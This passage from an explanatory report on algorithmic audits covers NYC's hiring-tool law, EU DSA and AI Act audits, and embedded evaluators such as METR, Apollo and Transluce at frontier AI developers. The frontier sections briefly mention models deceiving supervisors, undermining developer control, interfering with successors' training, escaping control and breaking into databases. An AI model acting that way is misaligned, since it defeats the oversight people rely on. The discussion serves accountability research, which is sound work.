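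Companies still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, although the public version gave no numbers of applicants. One auditor passed tools by its own standards, including some for which most of the demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. This is a fairly clear case of audit-washing, because the law itself sets no standard for passing.

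### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement system "ineffective".

The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one operator advised the caller to complain to the employer. Complaints were very rare, and the department had not investigated why.

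The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the audits' quality, the auditors' independence, the data and the posting of the audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

Those 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something and had at least tried to comply. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had not examined the employers who posted nothing. Because of null compliance, the lack of a posting is not evidence that an employer complied or that it didn't.

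Sources disagree about whether the department could investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no such power, while the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The Comptroller's view seems more plausible, since WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the commissioner's general power to issue subpoenas, and the department blamed its limited resources.

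The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement, but reporting what the city declined to do is against that interest.

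The agency has since grown stronger under Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and became commissioner at the start of 2026. WilmerHale reports that he has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy of using existing laws against technology companies. WilmerHale advises its clients to list their hiring tools, but the initiatives it describes mostly concern prices, subscriptions and chatbots. A better-funded agency could demand to know how an employer weighs a score, which no student or applicant can do, but it would have to look for violations on its own initiative, and the department declined to promise that.

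Legislators have done less about the audit duty itself. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change private employers' duties, which include publishing a ratio. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois instead prohibits discriminatory uses of AI and requires employers to give notice when they use it, under amendments to its human rights law that took effect in January 2026.

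The New York audit is currently of very little use to a rejected applicant. If the employer posts its documents where she can find them, she may learn that software assessed her and how a pooled group of people of her sex and race fared. She doesn't learn her own score or why she was rejected. She can ask for a different assessment method, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. She can complain to the city but can't sue under Local Law 144.

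A low impact ratio might help a job applicant in a federal discrimination case. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes how the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup by comparing the software's decisions across many applicants. But that case was about age, which a Local Law 144 audit doesn't measure.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids the problem of null compliance by having the European Commission designate the platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month and publish the list. Anyone can therefore see which services must be audited, and a missing report is a breach.

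Article 37 requires each of these companies to undergo an independent audit at least once a year at its own expense. The company chooses the auditor. The auditor may not have sold it related services in the previous year, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and may not serve for more than ten years in a row. The ten-year limit looks weak, because Gujarat's factories had to change auditors after three years and still got lenient reports.

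A DSA audit covers far more than New York's. The auditor must judge whether the platform met all its duties of care, from handling users' complaints to reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that the opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. It must also keep the documents behind its risk assessments for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request.

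The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", a standard from financial auditing that means a high but not absolute level of confidence. Hartmann and colleagues note that the draft rules told auditors to consider three sources of error. Inherent risk is the chance of a breach before the company does anything to prevent it, control risk is the chance that the company's safeguards miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors commonly multiply them:

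audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Take the DSA's ban on showing children advertisements based on profiling. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a platform's systems would break the ban, and its safeguards miss half of such breaches, the first two factors give 0.20. To keep the chance of wrongly approving the platform at 5 per cent, the auditor needs tests that miss no more than a quarter of the remaining breaches, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. (The 5 per cent is an illustration. The DSA gives no figure.)

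This works when everyone can recognise a breach. It is much less useful for the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, because nobody has agreed on what would breach that duty. The EU's detailed audit rules require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor with no other standard may end up confirming that a platform met a target it set for itself, much as a frontier AI developer's safety framework can determine how much the law requires of it.

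Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, anticipated something like this before the first reports appeared. They reviewed the audit provisions of the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act and asked who was likely to carry out the audits. They worried that traditional audit firms would take over the field and apply their usual practices. Standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines could then displace ambitious methods for studying algorithms.

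In the first round of compulsory platform audits, published in late 2024, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat, Pinterest and Google Search, and KPMG audited TikTok. This concentration leaves a regulator with few alternatives if it loses confidence in one of the firms, and it gives the firms a strong interest in keeping a handful of very large clients. It doesn't show that the audits were poor, and a large firm has the staff to examine a company of Google's size.

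Researchers have proposed ways to make the vaguer duties testable. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) recommends sampling content and checking it against the law. If an auditor draws 1,000 posts at random and lawyers judge 30 of them illegal, she can be fairly confident that the true share on the platform is between 2 and 4 per cent. This finding wouldn't depend on the platform's own benchmark, though someone would still have to decide how much illegal content is too much. Random samples are also likely to miss material that is serious but rare.

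*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four reports from the first round, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It focuses on recommender systems, the software that decides which posts a user sees, and on the duty to offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. An auditor could confirm from a document that this option exists, but to check that it works, she would have to create test accounts, switch profiling off and see whether the feed still follows what the accounts have watched. The paper argues for adding such algorithmic testing to the compliance review. It appeared in January 2026 but covers reports from 2024, so research is well behind the yearly audit cycle, whose third round was due in late 2026.

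### What the Commission did, and what researchers can demand

The Commission receives the audit reports and can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover. New York's job applicants have no comparable power over companies. However, it is hard to find a case in which an audit led the Commission to act.

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, ordering X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. It had opened the case in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports were public. The audits therefore can't have started the case, though they may have supplied evidence later.

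The complaint about researchers concerns Article 40, which may prove more useful to the public than the audits. It obliges the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already publicly accessible on the service. It also opens internal data to "vetted" researchers who are studying systemic risks. The procedure for internal data goes like this:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator. She has to disclose her funding, show that she is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, and promise to publish her results free of charge.
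2. If the regulator in the platform's home country approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request.
4. The regulator decides within another 15 days.

This comes close to the independent adjudicator, with deadlines, that disputes over auditors' access seem to need. The platform does not choose or pay the researcher, and it can't end the arrangement because it dislikes her conclusions. But the researcher picks her own question and doesn't have to judge whether the platform obeyed the law. Much of what the platforms do will go unexamined if nobody has the time or money to study it.

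The detailed rules for vetted access took effect only in October 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. That same month, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for accessing public data so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. Both companies had already faced questions about discrepancies in data they supplied to researchers.

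A platform user benefits from these audits mostly indirectly. She can read a redacted report on the platform's compliance, and she benefits if a negative audit opinion leads the platform to fix its complaints system or feed settings. If the platform removes her post, other parts of the DSA entitle her to reasons and an appeal. She can learn from the audit whether the appeals process meets the law in general, but the audit won't reopen her case.

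### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Neither law would help someone whom a European bank or employer rejected based on an AI system's recommendation. The AI Act covers such cases, and it classifies hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits as high-risk uses. Systems built for these uses need a conformity assessment, which the developer usually carries out itself.

The developer checks that its quality management meets the EU AI Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that it built the system and will monitor it as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in a public database. An outside "notified body" takes part mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices, and in some cases of biometric identification.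 A system that decides who gets a mortgage therefore usually won't get an outside examination.

The Act leaves developers some of the discretion that weakened New York's law. A developer may conclude that a tool on the high-risk list is exempt because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the developer has to document its reasoning for the authorities, and the exemption never covers tools that profile people, so most software that ranks job candidates should remain subject to the law. The exemption depends on what the tool does, not on how much weight an employer says it gives the score. Wright and colleagues recommend much the same change for New York.

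Self-assessment is defensible because a very large number of products will need assessment, outside assessors are scarce, and public authorities can still inspect a system afterwards. The fines, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, are large enough to matter. But outsiders might not examine a lending system until something has gone wrong and someone has noticed.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act, most hiring and lending systems |
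|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | In practice, the employer | The European Commission | At first, the developer |
| Who examines the system | An auditor whom the employer hires | An auditor whom the platform hires | The developer |
| Result | Impact ratios with no pass mark | A positive, qualified or negative opinion | A declaration of conformity |
| What the public sees | A summary on the employer's website | A report with redactions | An entry in a database |
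| Largest fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Once the rules apply, our refused loan applicant will be able to ask the bank to explain clearly what part the system played in its decision, and to complain to the national authority that supervises the market. She will gain more as an individual than New York's applicants do, but no independent auditor will have tested whether the system was any good.

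### Whether the early rounds were worth having

It may be unfair to judge these laws by their first few years. Financial auditing took decades to develop, and no trained workforce was ready in 2023. Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 severely but still think it was leading to some useful first steps. Employers had to find out what their software did, measure its results and consider whether they needed it. At least one stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though we don't know whether its human recruiters are any fairer.

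Auditors also learned from the work. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected the published audits, built software to automate the required tests and used the experience to suggest improvements for other cities. They sell this software, so they have a stake in more such laws. But Gerchick and colleagues, who have no such stake, also turned the audits into an open dataset and drew ten recommendations from it, including a central public archive and a standard format.

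The best evidence for this defence comes from the Comptroller's review. The law was weak, but it produced reports that volunteers and students tracked down and preserved. The state's auditors, who had more authority, could then use those reports to check the city's work on those 32 companies and embarrass the agency into promising changes. The review did not get any applicant a job, but this is roughly how one forum's findings are supposed to reach another.

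However, the early audit results survived largely by luck. Employers often posted each year's audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could match only 13 with a successor in 2024, and some of those successors appeared to reuse the previous year's data. People can learn from early audits only if someone keeps the results. New York's law does not require anyone to do so, while the DSA at least requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments.

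## Audits of frontier AI developers

A vendor may build a hiring or lending tool on a model rented from a frontier AI developer. The same model can read bank statements for our applicant's bank, sort job applications for another company and write code for thousands more, so a fault in it can affect more people than a fault in any one employer's software. Yet legislators dealt with these developers last. New York City began enforcing its audit requirement for hiring tools in 2023, while Illinois will not require yearly audits of frontier AI developers until 2028.

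### Why the developers with the widest reach came last

The earlier laws regulate particular uses, such as hiring, where an auditor can count which applicants advanced. A general-purpose model makes no single kind of decision to count. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse such a model, that researchers struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure, and that there is little agreement about the key risks.

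The companies also know far more about their models than legislators do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the resulting dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad policy if they act early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they act late. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was a compromise. The law lets frontier AI developers design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives public bodies a role in checking the disclosures. In the year after it passed, some of the risks became real when models found and exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases.

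These are good reasons to be cautious about writing detailed criteria, but weaker reasons to keep auditors out. Even without agreement on how dangerous a model is, an auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it announced. In practice, developers decided whether auditors could do this. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders who saw non-public information usually did so under contracts negotiated case by case. The public rarely saw the terms, and the developer could influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

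### Auditing a model or auditing a company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that such tests come too late, because a company's staff may use a model for months before the public does. During that time, a badly behaved model could do damage inside the company or interfere with the training of its successor. The Hugging Face breach began at that earlier stage, so no test of a finished model could have caught it.

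Much of the risk also depends on what the company does. Tests of two identical models would give the same result even if one developer monitored all internal use and stopped work after a warning, while the other monitored half of its internal use and continued work after a warning.

The scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore takes the whole company as its subject, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. It covers four kinds of risk:

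- deliberate misuse of AI, such as for cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour that harms users or other people
- theft of models or of users' data
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

For each kind, the auditor checks whether the company's claims are true and compares its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

Brundage and colleagues grade these audits by how much confidence they justify. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

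| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Report mainly on a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | A starting point for all frontier AI. This is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
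| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

As the last row of the table shows, nobody can yet audit a frontier AI developer in a way that excludes serious deception, so a Volkswagen-style fraud could go undetected in every audit possible today. The grades would at least make this weakness visible. A developer with an AAL-1 report would have to disclose that the auditor relied largely on the developer's own claims, whereas New York's law lets an employer call a few ratios an independent audit.

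Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. If an auditor concluded that a model was safe as long as the company kept a certain filter in place, that conclusion would lapse automatically if the company removed the filter. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review. This handles constant change better than New York's yearly audit, which remains valid for 12 months even if the vendor replaces the tool the next day.

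The scheme would give affected people less information than it gives the company. Directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues would also encourage audits through insurance and government purchasing, which would put little pressure on a developer that needed neither insurance nor government contracts. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three nonprofit or private evaluators that stand to get more work if companies adopt the scheme. These staff are also among the few people who have tried such work, so their view of what is feasible deserves some weight.

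### What the law requires

California's SB 53 does not require any developer to undergo an audit. A large frontier AI developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose with each new frontier model how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so. According to the Carnegie report, New York and Illinois have since followed California's approach.

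Illinois has gone further than the other two. Its SB 315 makes yearly independent audits mandatory from 2028. The delay gives evaluators time to recruit and train, and companies time to prepare. It also means that, for at least a year, a fast-changing industry will rely on whatever checks it agrees to.

California's SB 813, by contrast, provides for the state to designate IVOs but does not require developers to use them. Designation can help willing developers find a competent assessor, and it may help the public tell serious assessors from poor ones, but it does not protect people from developers that choose not to use an IVO. The 2025 text of a related Californian measure, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would list them publicly and take reports of misconduct. Connecticut has chosen to pilot outside verification. The FRONTIER AI Act is still a bill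 in Congress, so federal law does not yet require any developer to admit an auditor.

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model and test it against attack. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties are already in force, but they concern evaluations of models more than audits of companies, and a developer may do this testing itself.

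Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It may also proceed without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable when evaluators are scarce, but the developer makes the first judgment about who is qualified. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

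The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer cannot decline such an evaluation or choose who carries it out. This power comes closer to what Maas argues for than anything yet in force in the United States, although the Commission would have to be willing to use it.

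### The White House accord and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Their pledges included working with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord gave no dates. In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

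These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its pledge than it was with the White House commitments of 2023. But the pledges are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December for an audit that takes three years.

The accord also leaves largely open who counts as an auditor. OpenAI presents its agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. One of the four is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything, or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR now does much more, but a company could still meet a deadline for hiring an auditor by naming an organisation that has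 been careful not to call itself an auditor.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with some of the access its staff have. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.

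Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would therefore show this information to outsiders, who would share their evidence and conclusions with the public. This arrangement resembles Loi and Spielkamp's indirect public accountability, except that the auditors they describe have a legal right to truthful answers.

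METR sent six employees to Anthropic, which gave them equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, but it cannot veto the conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

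Anthropic also works with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

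Accenture has far more staff than METR, so it could ease the shortage of evaluators. But it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a harsh report on a leading model might frighten those clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other significant business seems meant to cover firms like Accenture, if its other dealings with Anthropic are large enough.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

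OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a pledge like Amodei's on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise states that the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's.

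The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots for which the evaluators published detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Scope | Assessments of severe risks, including how far AI speeds up AI research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
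| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Duration | "Ongoing", according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove sensitive information but cannot veto conclusions | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
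| Who can end it | Anthropic | It ends after four months unless OpenAI agrees to more | It ends after six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

OpenAI's conditions go beyond ordinary confidentiality. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it may not publish results about any such model. If it found that the unreleased model deceived its supervisors and the released one did not, the public would hear only about the released one. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will get the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. This meets the need for someone outside management to know the findings, though the committee's members are still part of OpenAI's own structure.

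Under the other condition, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it by other means. This keeps unchecked gossip out of the public report, but an embarrassing fact revealed by an employee may also be left out if OpenAI declines to confirm it and the documents don't show it.

Both evaluators can at least describe these restrictions. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Readers can then tell whether an evaluator tested for a problem and found none, or had no means of testing for it.

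Of the other two assessors, METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which may be valuable to OpenAI but gives the public little check on the company. He welcomes the four pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and he considers the evaluators credible. But he argues that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge, and he notes that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

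### What METR found and what it could not show

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what an embedded evaluator can achieve. In its largest assessment there, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may gain dangerous capabilities faster than it can develop safeguards.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as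 fast. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it had to leave out. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who cannot check that evidence have to trust METR's judgment.

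The redactions were also heavier than before in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access seems to have given METR more confidential information that it could not share.

Even so, the access let METR learn something the public could not. In August Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read the private version of that report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator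 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the company thought it might be to its own threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, so METR's disagreement had no automatic effect.

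METR's terms have improved over a short time. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026) was written for METR under an older agreement that allowed Anthropic to veto publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A defender of voluntary evaluation could fairly cite this as evidence of good faith. Republican political theory, however, objects to holding such power over others even when it is never used, and METR still published the review with Anthropic's permission. On that view, removing the veto was a gain even if Anthropic would never have used it.

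### Whether METR can check Anthropic

The sharpest criticism of the arrangement came before it started. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) responded to Amodei's proposal and answered the title's question with a flat no. The essay makes four complaints of varying strength.

Gyges objects most to METR's social ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. The ties are a concern because friends may share assumptions about which risks are worth examining, but they are hard to avoid in such a small field. For example, the contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53 include one person who has since joined Anthropic, another who has joined OpenAI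 and a third who works at Transluce.

METR's published record is evidence against the suspicion that it simply protects its friends. Besides the disagreement over the threshold, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. But this record doesn't resolve the worry that shared assumptions may have kept METR from noticing other faults.

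METR's finances are less straightforward. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges points out that the tokens are worth a lot of money. Tokens used to evaluate the company that supplied them are closer to an inspector's free entry to a factory than to a fee, but METR also uses them for research and engineering, and would miss them if the supply stopped. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges acknowledges being unable to prove that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR.

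METR's small size is a simpler problem. It has told the press it has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a small fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands of people. Six embedded staff can investigate a few important questions well, as METR has done, but they cannot watch the whole company, and METR now has work at OpenAI too.

Gyges ranks revocability last among the complaints, but it matters most to Maas's argument. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR could publicize the loss of access, and the prospect of that embarrassment would deter Anthropic somewhat, but least when METR was about to reveal something more embarrassing. More staff, cleaner funding and fewer friendships would not change this. A statute could, and a contract that gave METR a fixed term and enforceable rights could partly do so.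 Gyges suggests that Anthropic could at least have signed such a contract.

The complaint is fairer as a criticism of Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than of METR, which doesn't claim the powers of a regulator. METR can discover facts and publish conclusions, but someone else has to impose any consequences, and nobody in the United States is currently obliged to do so.

### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

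These evaluators almost exclusively examine severe risks, such as models that escape control. Critics often say that this focus on catastrophe neglects people who are denied a loan, a job or a benefit by an AI system.

The law's wording gives the charge some support. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Suppose a flaw in a rented model led lenders to wrongly refuse 20,000 of 20 million applicants. Many of those refused might lose a home or a business, but their losses would not count, however large in total, because they would come from many separate refusals rather than a single incident.

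Evaluators and legislators also have limited attention. An evaluator who spends four months looking for hidden disloyalty in a model can't use that time to check whether it misreads the bank statements of people who are paid in cash. If legislators believed that embedded evaluators had made AI companies accountable in general, they might see less need for audits of how the models affect ordinary applicants and claimants.

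Catastrophic risks from AI also fall on people who never agreed to them, and these people have even less protection than loan applicants who are refused. Someone who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that a model helped to start. Like the pedestrian killed by Uber's vehicle, she could not protect herself by choosing another company, and no court could make good the loss. On the republican view, a developer that decides alone how much of this risk to accept dominates her even if no harm ever occurs. Examining such risks is therefore part of the same task as examining loan decisions.

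This reply justifies auditing for catastrophic risks, but not assigning nearly all auditors to them. Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits than companies have accepted, covering errors that harm individual users and effects such as addiction. Audits of developers would also miss some everyday harms. An audit of Anthropic or OpenAI could not reveal that our bank set its cut-off too high or that its loan officers ignore appeals, since those are the bank's decisions. It could reveal a fault in a model that affects every vendor renting it, which an audit of a single bank is unlikely to trace to its source.

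A sensible way to divide the work would be to audit developers for catastrophic risks and faults that deployers inherit, and to audit deployers for the decisions they make about people. In 2026 the voluntary work at frontier AI developers mainly covers the first task. METR and Transluce will not tell our applicant whether the model misread her bank statements, and neither can make the bank look at them again.

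## What affected people can do with an audit's findings

An audit's findings help affected people only if someone acts on them, such as a customer, a legislator, a court or the organisation's own managers. In three well-known cases, one about face-analysis software and two about benefits, the outcome depended on whether any of these parties had both the power and a reason to act.

### Face-analysis products after a public audit

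Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru needed only black-box access for *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each face by gender and skin type, and submitted the photographs to products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify faces by gender. The products misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but about 21 to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. This difference was not visible in their overall error rates, which were between 6 and 12 per cent.

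For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018, using the same photographs. They added two companies that the original test had not included, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
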